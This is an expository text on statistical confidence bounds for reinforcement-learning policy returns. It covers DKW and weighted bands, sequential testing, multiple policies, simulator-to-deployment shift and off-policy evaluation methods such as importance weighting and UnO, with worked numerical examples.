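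With c = 6.2, the weighted band's half-width at the median is 3.1/√n, more than twice that of the DKW band. In small samples, the weighted band is no narrower even in the tails. With 500 episodes, its upper limit on the probability of a return below the lowest one observed is about 7%, compared with 6% for DKW. The weighted band becomes narrower there only with about 700 episodes or more.

Testers can avoid this by weighting less strongly. *Bi-log-concave distribution functions* (2015) and *Bi-s\*-Concave Distributions* (2020) describe bands whose width is proportional to (F(1 − F)) raised to a power between 0 and 1/2. A power of 0 gives a band of constant width. Another version, due to Eicker, replaces F with F̂ under the square root. This makes the band easy to compute, but the band has no usable width where F̂ is 0, which is where a tester worried about unseen disasters needs a limit.

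*Goodness-of-fit tests based on sup-functionals of weighted empirical processes* (2014) reports better performance with a different weight function. In simulations with moderate sample sizes, its band was as wide as the constant-width band in the middle and narrower in the tails. Compared with a band of Eicker's type, it was narrower in the middle and about as wide in the tails. Constants for weighted bands often come from large-sample limits, but a guarantee for 100 episodes needs a constant determined for n = 100, which a tester can find by simulating uniform random numbers.

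### Choosing a band before seeing the data

The choice of bound depends on which statements the tester plans to make. An exact binomial limit is best for a single threshold, and a rank-based limit is best for a single quantile. For a few thresholds in the tail, the tester can split δ among them. A Berk–Jones band suits CVaR or a range of low quantiles, and DKW suits the middle of the distribution.

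DKW is also convenient when a calculation needs many thresholds, because one value of ε covers them all, however many there are. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses it this way to bound an image classifier's average confidence score after a small change to the image. The bound is a weighted sum of limits at many score levels.

Often one threshold matters much more than the others. The tester can then use half of δ for an exact limit at that threshold and the other half for a DKW band covering the rest. In the example with 200 episodes, 2 of them bad, this lowers the limit at that threshold from 9.7% to 3.6%. The band's half-width rises from 0.087 to 0.096, so every other limit is about one percentage point higher.

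The tester has to make all of these choices before the test, like the choice between the two one-sided curves. If a tester computes a DKW band and a Berk–Jones band, each at 95%, and reports whichever makes the policy look better, the reported limits can be wrong in up to 10% of tests. DKW tends to fail near the middle of the distribution and Berk–Jones near its ends, so the two are often wrong on different batches. The same problem arises from trying several sets of thresholds, ways of dividing δ or confidence levels.

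A tester who wants to use two bands can compute each at 97.5% and take the tighter limit at every threshold. This is valid because both bands hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%. The tester can also run some pilot episodes, compare the bands on them, and then test the policy on fresh episodes with the band that did best.

Vincent and colleagues recommend a written testing plan that fixes the number of episodes and the rule for drawing starting conditions before any data are collected. The plan should also name the band, δ and any special thresholds. If the band is uniform, the plan doesn't have to specify which quantile to report. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla use this freedom to let people choose the coverage of a prediction set after seeing how large the set is.

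## Keeping a bound valid under repeated looks, several policies and changed conditions

The bounds in the previous sections hold when the tester runs a planned number of independent episodes with one fixed policy, under the conditions in which the policy will later operate. Real tests often break one of these requirements. The formula still produces a bound, but its true confidence level may be 65% or 10% instead of 95%. The tester can't detect this from the number itself and has to look for warning signs in how the test was run.

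### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in at most 1% of episodes. If the tester fixes the length of the test beforehand, it is enough to see no failures in 299 episodes, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. But the tester might instead start with 299 episodes, extend the test to 473 if the policy doesn't pass, and then to 628 if it still doesn't. If the policy's true failure rate is slightly above 1%, each test alone would wrongly certify it just under 5% of the time. Running the tests in sequence raises this to about 9%, because each extension gives the policy another chance to pass by luck.

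Starting again after every failure is worse. A policy that fails in 2% of episodes will eventually succeed 299 times in a row. This takes about 21,000 episodes on average, or less than six hours in a simulator that runs one episode per second.

The DKW band has the same weakness. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, unless every return is the same, the largest gap between F̂ and F eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n. A tester who redraws the fixed-n band after every episode and never stops is therefore certain to draw one that doesn't contain F.

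*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes adding trials to an inconclusive test as a form of p-hacking, which means repeating an analysis until it gives the desired result. Adding trials is tempting in robotics, where people often have time for only 10 to 60. The sign of this kind of p-hacking is a sample size that nobody can explain without referring to the results.

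The simplest way to keep the band valid under repeated looks is to plan the looks in advance. A tester who wants to check the band at 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 episodes can give each look a failure probability of δ/4. The two-sided band is then 17% wider than it would be for a single look, and the tester may stop at any of the four.

### Bands that hold at every sample size

A time-uniform band holds at all sample sizes at once, so the tester can look after every episode. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, extended the DKW inequality in this way. At 95% confidence, their half-width is

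εₙ = 0.85·√( (ln ln(e·n) + 8.3) / n ).

With probability at least 95%, F̂ stays within εₙ of F at every threshold and for every n. The price is about twice the width of the fixed-n band:

| Episodes n | One planned look | Four planned looks | Every n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.159 | 0.269 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0159 | 0.0277 |

A half-width of 0.05 now takes about 3,030 episodes instead of 738. In the running example, the two-sided band's lower bound on the mean falls from 0.708 to 0.588. In return, the tester can stop for any reason, continue after stopping, or report the band from an earlier sample size.

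The proof divides the sample sizes into blocks that grow exponentially. F̂ changes little within a block, so a single inequality bounds the chance of a failure anywhere in it. These chances shrink from block to block fast enough that they sum to less than δ. A simpler method gives the fixed-n band at each n a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²), and these probabilities sum to δ over all n. The resulting band is slightly narrower than Howard and Ramdas's at 100 episodes, with a half-width of 0.259, but wider at 1,000, with a half-width of 0.095, and the relative gap keeps growing after that.

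A confidence band for F that holds at all times must be wider than one for a fixed n, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that its half-width can shrink no faster than √(ln ln n/(2n)) when F is continuous. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) uses the corresponding rate for the mean, σ√(2 ln ln n/n), as its benchmark for bounds that hold at all times.

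The tester can narrow the band by committing in advance not to use it before a sample size m. The logarithms then contain n/m instead of n. With m = 100, the half-width at 100 episodes falls from 0.269 to 0.245. Howard and Ramdas also give narrower bounds for a single quantile chosen in advance. After 1,000 episodes, the single-quantile lower bound on the 10% quantile is the sample's 5.3% quantile, whereas the band for all quantiles gives the 1.3% quantile.

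For the mean alone, the betting method already allows repeated looks. If the claimed mean is true, then by Ville's inequality the tester's wealth has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 at any point, not just at the end. In the earlier example of betting against a mean of 0.75 with a stake of 1, if every tenth episode is bad, the wealth first reaches 20 at episode 49. The tester can stop there and reject the claim.

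### When the returns drift during the test

Time-uniform bands of this kind still assume that every episode has the same distribution. If a robot's motors wear down, each episode has its own distribution function, and a single return is not enough to estimate it. What the tester can still bound is the running average

F̄ₙ(x) = (1/n)·Σ P(Gᵢ ≤ x, given all earlier episodes).

For independent episodes with the same distribution, F̄ₙ is simply F.

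Mineiro and Howard (2023), in *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity*, constructed the first bands for this average that hold at all thresholds and sample sizes. For returns between 0 and 1, their method places increasingly fine grids over this range and divides δ among all the grid points. F̄ₙ never decreases as the threshold rises, so the upper limit at the next grid point above a threshold is also valid at the threshold itself. A finer grid brings this point closer but gives it a smaller share of δ. The method tries finer grids until no observed return lies between the threshold and the grid point.

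Mineiro and Howard call their bands "always valid and sometimes trivial". The bands can remain wide however long the test lasts, and an artificial example shows why no method can rule this out. Suppose each return takes one of two values with equal probability. After each episode, the environment places the next pair of values just above the one that occurred. If the lower value occurred, the new pair also lies below the higher one. The values converge to a threshold above every observed return, so F̂ is 1 there. But in about half the episodes, the higher value lay above this threshold and could have occurred instead. F̄ₙ is therefore about 3/4 at the threshold, and the gap stays at about 1/4 however many episodes are run.

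Real environments rarely behave like this. The bands become narrow if the returns don't concentrate on an ever smaller part of the range. In one simulation, each return changed the distribution of later ones, so different runs drifted towards different averages. The bands followed both of the runs that Mineiro and Howard plotted. However, the DKW band was narrower when the returns were identically distributed and confined to a very small interval.

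*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* replaces the fixed grid with the observed returns themselves. Each new return can split the gap between two earlier ones. If N returns have split the gap around x, and K of them were above x, the upper limit is

F̂(x) + K/n + λ/8 + (N·ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(λn),

where λ is a constant that the tester chooses beforehand. In the running example there are only two distinct returns, so N is at most 2. With λ = 0.64, the upper limit between 0.2 and 0.9 is 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.27, and the lower bound on the mean is about 0.68. This beats the 0.588 from Howard and Ramdas's band, even though it needs no assumption about independence. With a fixed λ, the half-width never falls below λ/8, so a long test needs a series of values for λ with δ divided among them. For 1,000 independent, continuously distributed returns, a well-chosen λ gives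 a half-width of about 0.09 at a typical threshold, close to Howard and Ramdas's 0.087.

A lower bound on the average return during a test may still be the wrong one for deployment. If wear steadily lowers a robot's expected return from 0.9 to 0.5 during the test, the average is 0.7. A lower bound of 0.65 would be correct for that average, but the robot's expected return is 0.5 by the end of the test. Plotting the returns in the order they occurred usually reveals such a trend.

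### Choosing among several policies

A tester who computes independent 95% bounds for ten policies has up to a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance that at least one is false. The risk is greatest if the tester then picks the policy with the highest bound. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies, each tested on its own episodes. Their bounds differ only by luck, so the highest is true only if all 100 are. If each bound has exactly 95% confidence, that happens in only 0.6% of cases. If one policy is so much better that it always has the highest bound, its bound keeps its 95% confidence. The tester doesn't know which case applies, so has to allow for the worst case.

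Computing each of the ten bounds with a failure probability of δ/10 corrects this. For 100 episodes, the one-sided half-width rises by a third, from 0.122 to 0.163, and the running example's lower bound on the mean falls from 0.720 to 0.684. The half-width grows slowly with the number of policies, and for 1,000 policies it is 1.8 times as large as for one. If episodes are independent across policies, 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/10) can replace δ/10, but this tightens the bounds only negligibly.

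Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg of uncertain mass and friction. They generated 20 plans, ran each 30 times, and picked the plan with the best bound on the 70% quantile of its cost. Over 500 repetitions at a nominal confidence of 80%, the uncorrected bound was false more than 20% of the time, while the corrected bound stayed within that limit.

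Selecting a policy on one set of episodes and certifying it on another is often better. Suppose the tester can run 1,000 episodes for ten policies. Giving each policy 100 episodes and using δ/10 leads to the bound of 0.684 if the winner's returns are those of the running example. The tester can instead give each policy 50 episodes, choose a winner by any rule, and run it for 500 fresh episodes. The half-width is then 0.055 with the full δ, and the same proportions of good and bad returns give a bound of 0.781. The selection is less reliable with 50 episodes than with 100, but a poor choice does not invalidate the certificate. If the winner misses its target, the tester can try the runner-up only if they reserved part of δ for it from the start.

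Separate bounds on two policies can fail to show that one is better, even when a direct comparison would. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90 of 100 episodes and policy B in 75. With half of δ allotted to each bound, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for A is 82.4% and the upper bound for B is 83.1%. These ranges overlap, so the tester cannot conclude from them that A is better. Fisher's exact test compares the two counts directly. By that test, a difference this large would occur in well under 1% of cases if the policies were equally good. The direct test is more sensitive, but Vincent et al. (2024) point out that such tests do not give bounds on each policy's success rate. A clear difference therefore does not show that either policy is good.

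Snyder and colleagues made the direct comparison sequential. After each pair of episodes, their method, STEP, either stops with a finding that one policy is better or continues, up to a maximum set in advance. If the policies are too close to tell apart by then, the test ends without a decision. The total chance of wrongly preferring the new policy stays below δ for every pair of success rates at which the new policy is no better. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods.

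### Episodes that are not independent

Random seeds cause two different problems. If ten parallel simulators start from the same seed, 100 episodes may consist of ten different episodes repeated ten times each. The one-sided half-width should then be 0.387, for n = 10, instead of 0.122. Returns that agree to the last digit are the usual symptom, and separate seeds are the remedy. (Running many episodes within one randomly drawn task causes a milder form of the same problem.)

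Reusing one set of seeds for several policies is less serious, because each policy's own episodes are still independent and each bound remains valid by itself. The bounds for different policies are no longer independent, but the δ/10 correction does not require them to be.

State carried over from one episode to the next, such as the can-collecting robot's leftover charge, is harder to detect. Suppose neighbouring returns have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further shift. The variance of the average is then about three times what it would be for independent shifts, so 100 shifts carry about as much information about the mean as 33 independent ones. Entering n = 33 into the formula shows roughly how much the correlation affects the bound, but the result is not guaranteed because the correlation is only an estimate. Fully recharging the robot before each shift solves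 the problem. If no reset is possible, the tester can use a band for F̄ₙ, which allows any dependence.

Policies can also change unintentionally during a test. A program may keep learning, reduce its rate of random exploration or update the averages it uses to rescale observations. The episodes then come from a series of policies, and the last one may never have run for a complete episode. The tester should save a copy of the policy, switch off all updates and run new episodes. Training episodes do not count, because the policy has already adapted to them.

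The surroundings can also change during a test, as in Vincent and colleagues' example of a robot that relies on cameras and is still being tested after sunset. If a tester comparing two policies runs all of A's episodes in the afternoon and all of B's in the evening, the tester cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the policies or the light. Choosing at random which policy runs next avoids this problem.

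### When deployment differs from the test

A test in a simulator gives a bound on the returns in that simulator. To transfer it to the real world, the tester needs a limit on how different the two are. Let F be the distribution function in the test and F′ the one in deployment, and suppose that F′(x) ≤ F(x) + η at every threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, F also lies below F̂ + ε everywhere. Combining the two inequalities gives

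F′(x) ≤ F(x) + η ≤ F̂(x) + ε + η

for all x at once. Widening the upper edge of the band by η therefore restores the guarantee. A two-sided band also needs F(x) ≤ F′(x) + η, and then both edges move by η.

With η = 0.05, the running example's lower bound on the mean falls from 0.720 to 0.675. Running more episodes in the simulator shrinks ε but leaves η unchanged. Even with infinitely many simulated episodes in the same proportions, the bound would be only 0.785, compared with an average of 0.83.

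Justifying a value for η is difficult, but one case is easy. If at most 5% of deployed episodes involve something that the test left out, such as a wet floor, and the rest follow the tested distribution, then η = 0.05 is enough, however badly those 5% turn out. Running the policy for 50 episodes in the real world can't show that η is smaller than 0.173, because that is the one-sided half-width of a band drawn from 50 returns. That band would also be at least as tight as the widened simulator band.

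### The 2023 guarantees for simulated robots

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent et al., 2023) brought many of these points together for robotics. Its bounds on the mean, quantiles, CVaR and failure probability depend only on the simulated costs, so they apply to any robot and any planning method.

The basic bounds assume that the simulator reproduces reality exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that this is never quite true and calculate how much confidence the user loses. For the mean and CVaR, a shift of η leaves a failure probability of at most

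δ′ = exp(−2n(ε − η)²), for η up to √(ln(1/(2δ))/(2n)).

The bound still holds after the shift if F exceeds F̂ by no more than ε − η. At a nominal confidence of 95% and η = 0.05, the formula gives the following values.

| Simulated episodes | One-sided ε | Confidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 65% |
| 200 | 0.087 | 41% |
| 400 | 0.061 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | no guarantee |

Running more simulations makes an uncorrected bound less reliable, because the band narrows around the simulator's distribution function and can eventually exclude the real one. Widening the band by η prevents this, and Vincent and colleagues give versions of all their bounds with this correction.

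The formulas were tested by changing the randomness of a simulated robot's starting position after the bound had been computed. For a running robot, the Half Cheetah, a quantile bound held at least as often as predicted. It held more often than predicted when the starting position became less random, because that change made high costs rarer, while the formula treats every shift as harmful. For a four-legged robot, the Ant, the failure bounds were widened by an allowance of 0, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. They kept their nominal confidence of 80% whenever the actual shift was within the allowance.

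Another experiment with the Ant tested whether a bound can screen out unsafe policies. A policy counted as safe if the robot's body stayed within a set range of heights in at least 70% of episodes. Each test had only ten episodes and an error limit of 20%, so a policy passed if it failed in at most one episode. An unsafe policy passes this test at most 15% of the time. But because the test uses only ten episodes, it also rejects a policy that succeeds in 90% of episodes about 26% of the time.

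Later work moved from simulators to real robots. In a 2024 paper, Vincent and colleagues test policies that imitate human demonstrations by running them directly in new surroundings. This removes the need to guess η for those surroundings but makes each episode more laborious. Their bound on the success rate adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes, so that it holds with exactly the chosen confidence. A tester who redraws the random number until the bound looks good loses the guarantee. Nishimura and Itkina, two of Vincent's co-authors, also worked on STEP, which reduces the number of real episodes needed by letting the tester stop early.

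### A range taken from the data

The last mistake is to set a, the lowest possible return, to the lowest observed return. In the running example, using 0.2 instead of the true limit of 0 raises the DKW bound on the mean from 0.720 to 0.744, but the higher bound no longer protects against returns below 0.2 that the sample missed.

The DKW bound then fails, just as the normal formula does, for the earlier policy that returns 0.9 but crashes in 1% of episodes. In the 37% of tests without a crash, the lowest observed return is 0.9, and the bound on the mean is also 0.9.

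The limit has to come from the task. If the reward in one step cannot fall below r, r is not positive, and an episode has at most T steps, then the undiscounted return cannot fall below T·r. If the reward in one step has no lower limit, the tester can clip the returns, but must choose the clipping point before seeing them. For the Ant, Vincent and colleagues limited the total cost over 20 steps to between −40 and 0.

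## Bounding a new policy's returns from episodes of an old one

Running a new policy is sometimes too risky until there is evidence that it works. A hospital will not try a new insulin rule on patients just to obtain its F̂, but it may have logged episodes from the rule it already uses. Off-policy evaluation infers the returns of the new policy from episodes of the old one. Papers usually call the old policy the behaviour policy and the new one the evaluation policy.

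### Reweighting the logged episodes

The old policy's episodes are informative about the new policy's returns because both policies act in the same environment and differ only in how often they choose each action. If the new policy would produce an episode twice as often as the old policy, that episode should count twice.

Consider an episode h with states s₁, …, s_T and actions a₁, …, a_T. Under the new policy π, its probability is

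P_π(h) = d(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_T|s_T),

where d is the distribution of starting states and p gives the environment's transition probabilities. The old policy β has the same formula with β in place of π. The tester does not know d or p, but both cancel when one probability is divided by the other. What remains is the importance weight, a product of one ratio per step:

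w = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/β(a_T|s_T).

The average of wG over episodes of the old policy is the mean return of the new one:

E_β[wG] = Σ P_β(h) · (P_π(h)/P_β(h)) · G(h) = Σ P_π(h) · G(h) = μ.

The same calculation works for F. If the tester replaces G(h) with 1 for episodes that return at most x and with 0 for all others, the sum is the probability that the new policy returns at most x. The weighted distribution function

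F̂(x) = (1/n) · (sum of the weights of all episodes with a return of at most x)

is therefore an unbiased estimate of the new policy's F at every threshold.

Suppose the 100 episodes of the running example come from an old policy that tosses a coin once per episode to choose between a fast and a careful manoeuvre. Eight of the 50 fast episodes and two of the 50 careful ones returned 0.2. The new policy chooses the careful manoeuvre 90% of the time, so careful episodes have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and fast ones a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted share of bad episodes is (2 × 1.8 + 8 × 0.2)/100 = 5.2%, down from 10%, and the estimated mean rises from 0.83 to 0.864.

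The weighted returns lie between 0 and 1.8, so Hoeffding's margin is 1.8 times as large as it would be for returns between 0 and 1. The 95% lower bound on the new policy's mean is 0.643. If the same average had come from 100 episodes of the new policy, the bound would have been 0.741.

### Recorded probabilities and untried actions

The tester needs to know the old policy's probability of choosing each logged action. An automated system can record this probability at every step, but a human decision-maker usually can't.

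The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Suppose 5% of the new policy's episodes would include an action that the old policy never took. The log contains no such episodes, so the weighted average treats them as if they had returned 0. In an appendix to *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) show that this only lowers the expected estimate when returns are never negative, so a lower bound on the mean remains valid. (If returns can be negative, the tester first subtracts the lowest possible return a.)

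An upper limit on the share of bad episodes has no such protection, because all of the missing 5% could be bad and the weighted count would include none of them. A tester who suspects such gaps can instead compute a lower bound on the weighted share of good episodes and subtract it from 1, which counts the missing episodes as bad.

### Twenty steps and a weight of 3,325

Reweighting loosens the bound only modestly when each episode has one decision, but in longer episodes the weights from each decision multiply. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new policy chooses one of them 75% of the time. Each step multiplies the episode's weight by 1.5 if the old policy took the action the new policy prefers, and by 0.5 otherwise. An episode with the preferred action at every step has a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, but the old policy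 produces such an episode only about once in a million.

The average weight is still 1, but half the episodes have a weight of 0.056 or less. About 13% have a weight above 1, and these carry about 90% of the total weight. A common rule of thumb for estimating how many episodes of the new policy the logged episodes are worth is to divide their number by the average squared weight, which is 1.25²⁰, or about 87. By that measure, 100 logged episodes are worth little more than one episode of the new policy. Doubling the number of steps squares both the largest weight and the average squared weight, which researchers call the curse of horizon.

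Bounds that depend on the range require far too many episodes under these conditions. For returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.1 with 150 episodes of the new policy. With logged episodes and a range of 3,325, the same margin requires about 1.7 billion episodes. In the empirical Bernstein bound, the range term alone requires 286,000.

The DKW inequality doesn't apply to the weighted F̂ either. It requires an F̂ that rises by 1/n at each return and ends at 1, but the weighted one rises by w/n. If the coin in the running example had come up careful 55 times instead of 50, the weights would have added up to 108 and F̂ would have ended at 1.08. The inequality also requires the episodes to be identically distributed, which they are not if the log combines episodes from several old policies.

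A tester with a single old policy can still apply DKW to the products wG, treating them as ordinary data with a lower limit of 0. This gives Anderson's lower bound on the mean, which needs no upper limit. It doesn't bound the quantiles or CVaR of the new policy's returns, because wG has a different distribution from those returns. The bound on the mean also discards the largest values, which contribute most of the mean in weighted data.

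### Truncating the largest weights

Thomas and colleagues solved the range problem by replacing each weighted return X = wG with Y = min(X, c) for some threshold c. Clipping can't raise the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. They then applied the empirical Bernstein bound to the clipped returns, with c as the range instead of the largest possible weighted return. In the general version, each episode can have its own threshold, which lets the tester combine logs from several old policies.

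A high threshold c makes the bound's range term large, while a low one lowers the mean too much. The threshold must not depend on the values used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the episodes to predict which c will give the highest bound, then compute the bound from the rest.

They first tested the method on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. Episodes had 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest among 100,000 logged episodes was about 316. The average was 0.191, and the 95% lower bounds on the mean were as follows.

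| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| DKW (Anderson) | 0.055 |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

Returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the first two bounds are vacuous. The DKW bound sets the highest 0.43% of the weighted returns to 0, which lowers the average by 0.136. About 430 of the 100,000 episodes therefore supplied 71% of the estimate. The best threshold for the truncated bound was around 100.

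The second test used a simulator built with data from a large company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. At each of 20 steps, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement and earned a reward of 1 for a click. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million logged episodes, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. Thomas and colleagues thought this margin might not justify the cost of switching. They added 3 million episodes, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy in the simulator for a million episodes, and the bound from all 6 million was 0.081. (The paper prints 0.81, evidently a misprint.) Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million episodes.

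If clicks are roughly independent, the normal approximation suggests that a direct test of the new policy would need about 2,600 visitors to tell 0.086 from 0.0765. Evaluating the policy without running it took a log several hundred times larger. The case study looks at the data three times, with 95% confidence each time, so its three bounds are guaranteed to hold together with only 85% confidence.

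*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later method, from 2024, that controls large weights by smoothing the ratios logarithmically instead of cutting them off. The method's bounds also remain valid when the tester uses the same log to select the policy.

### Universal Off-Policy Evaluation

A hospital cannot learn from a bound on the mean how often the new insulin rule would lead to a dangerous day. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, extended the approach to the whole distribution function. Their method, UnO, has four steps.

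1. Choose thresholds κ₁, …, κ_K, called key points, and divide δ among them.
2. For each key point, give every logged episode the value w if its return is at most κ and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is F(κ).
3. Compute a confidence interval for each of these means with any method that is valid for weighted data, such as truncation.
4. Extend the intervals to a staircase-shaped band, as with the binomial limits at 20 thresholds.

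The band contains the new policy's F with probability at least 1 − δ, so the tester can use it to bound the mean, quantiles and CVaR, as with a DKW band.

In the running example with two manoeuvres, suppose the tester chose a single key point at 0.85. An estimated 5.2% of the new policy's episodes return 0.85 or less, and Hoeffding's margin is 22.0%, so the upper bound on that share is 27.2%. In the worst case, 27.2% of episodes return 0 and the rest return 0.85. The lower bounds are then 0.619 for the mean, 0.85 for the 30% quantile and 0.078 for the CVaR of the worst 30%. The estimate of that CVaR is 0.779. The bound on the mean is only slightly below the 0.643 that Hoeffding's inequality gives directly.

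More key points make the staircase finer, but each gets a smaller share of δ. Chandak and colleagues use log n key points, about 11 for 95,000 episodes. Dividing δ equally among 11 points makes a Hoeffding margin about a third wider. Chandak and colleagues use 5% of the logged episodes to find the positions and shares of δ that give the narrowest band. A tester who cares only about CVaR can instead choose the positions that give the best bound on CVaR, which tends to move the points towards low returns.

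The experiments covered a diabetes simulator in which each episode was one day of treatment, a recommender system, and a grid world. In the grid world, the agent saw only part of the state and the log came from two old policies. UnO's bounds on the mean were competitive with those of Thomas and colleagues. For the variance, UnO often needed a tenth as much data as an earlier specialised bound, because the earlier bound involves the square of a weighted average. Bounds on the variance and CVaR narrowed more slowly than bounds on the median.

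Chandak and colleagues also tried a bootstrap version, which gave much tighter intervals but didn't guarantee coverage. The support for UnO's 95% coverage comes from the proof, because they repeated each experiment only 30 times, which is too few to confirm it. Even 30 successes in a row would show only that a method fails less than 9.5% of the time.

The logs in these experiments were also unusually favourable. Each old policy followed the new policy's action probabilities at least half the time and otherwise acted at random, so no single ratio could exceed 2. Logs from a policy designed independently of the new one may have far larger ratios.

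### Hidden information and drifting environments

Suppose a hospital's old system gave an aggressive treatment to 80% of robust patients and 20% of frail ones, and half of all patients are robust. The treatment succeeds for 90% of robust patients and 50% of frail ones, so a new policy that always uses it would succeed 70% of the time. The log doesn't show which patients were robust. An analyst who uses the log to estimate the old system's treatment probability gets 50%, gives each treated patient a weight of 2, and estimates that the new policy would succeed 82% of the time.

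If the system recorded its actual probabilities, treated robust patients have a weight of 1/0.8 and treated frail patients a weight of 1/0.2. The expected estimate is then exactly 70%, even though the analyst never learns who was robust. Chandak and colleagues prove this in general and give the example of automated loan decisions that once used race or gender. UnO's finite-sample guarantee requires the recorded probabilities. If the probabilities are estimated instead, the estimate of the return still converges to the right answer with infinite data, provided the old policy used only information in the log. If the policy used other information, the estimate may be wrong even with infinite data.

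A log also contains only past episodes, but the new policy will run in the future. If the future F differs from the past F by at most a known amount, the tester can widen the band by that amount, as with a simulator. For gradual drift, Chandak and colleagues assume that the new policy's F at each key point follows a smooth curve over time. They fit this curve to the weighted values by regression and extrapolate it to a future episode.

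They tested this on a recommender system in which users' interest in five items changed over 1,000 episodes. The ordinary UnO band was adequate when there was no drift, and it was narrower than the extrapolated band. When interests drifted fast, it could miss the future distribution badly, while the extrapolated band was wider and more accurate. The extrapolated band's coverage is only approximate, though, and the tester has to choose a family of curves flexible enough to fit the drift.

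UnO also assumes a log of fixed size. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* constructs weighted bands that hold at every sample size, even when the weights have no upper limit.

### Counting the bad episodes directly

Since UnO, several papers have tried to narrow the weighted band. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) proved the first DKW-type inequality for the weighted F̂. The inequality applies to contextual bandits, which are tasks with one decision per episode. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) makes the band's width depend on the weights in the log and adds a separate allowance for actions that the old policy rarely or never took.

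For longer episodes, Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, combine weighting with a learned model of the environment. The weights are then needed only to correct the model's errors, so a large weight has little effect when the model is good. The researchers also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on their error bounds by more than a constant factor.

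How the tester summarises the log also matters. Suppose the tester wants to show that at most 1% of the new policy's episodes are bad. The tester can estimate this share by adding up the weights of the bad episodes and dividing by the number of logged episodes, or by doing the same with the good episodes and subtracting the result from 1. The two methods give the same answer on episodes of the new policy itself, but not on logged episodes, because the weights of the good episodes vary a great deal and there are 99 times as many of them.

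Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, quantify the difference for single decisions. On a family of problems they construct for the proof, the required number of episodes grows in proportion to the largest weight W with either method. A tester who keeps only the weighted indicators of good episodes needs more data by a factor of order p/(1 − p), where p is the share of episodes that must be good. For p = 99%, this is 99. No analysis of the same indicators can remove this factor. The tester can remove it by also storing the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares for each policy, and using them to recover the totals for the bad episodes.

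This advice conflicts with the safeguard against untried actions, which relies on counting good episodes. Counting bad episodes gives the tighter limit, but only if the old policy tried everything the new one might do. The range also remains a problem, because with W = 3,325 the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound on the share of bad episodes takes about 2.9 million episodes to fall below 1%.

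### Methods without episode weights

The product of ratios is so large because it reweights whole episodes. Some methods instead reweight single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The weight is the ratio of how often the new policy visits that combination of state and action to how often the old policy does. In the 20-step example, if the actions do not influence later states, this ratio never exceeds 1.5, however long the episode.

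*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) estimates these ratios implicitly, without knowing the old policy's action probabilities. It considers every reweighting of the logged transitions that stays close to equal weights, and reports the lowest and highest values of the new policy that these reweightings allow. For the interval to be correct, the transitions should be independent or nearly so, and the chosen features must be able to represent the new policy's value function, q(s, a). This is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the new policy from then on. The 95% coverage holds only in the limit of large samples. Dai and colleagues also derived a finite-sample correction, but found it conservative and left it out of their experiments.

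Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a guarantee for finite samples. Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which states that q(s, a) equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of q at the next step. For the true q, the difference

q(s, a) − r − γ·q(s′, a′)

has an expected value of zero at every transition, where s′ is the next state and a′ an action that the new policy would choose there. For a wrong q, these differences generally show a pattern. Feng and colleagues measure the pattern with a single number and prove that, for the true q, it exceeds a limit proportional to √(ln(2/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. The tester keeps every candidate for q that stays within the limit and reports the lowest and highest mean return among them. The procedure resembles finding the worst distribution inside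 a band, with value functions in place of distribution functions.

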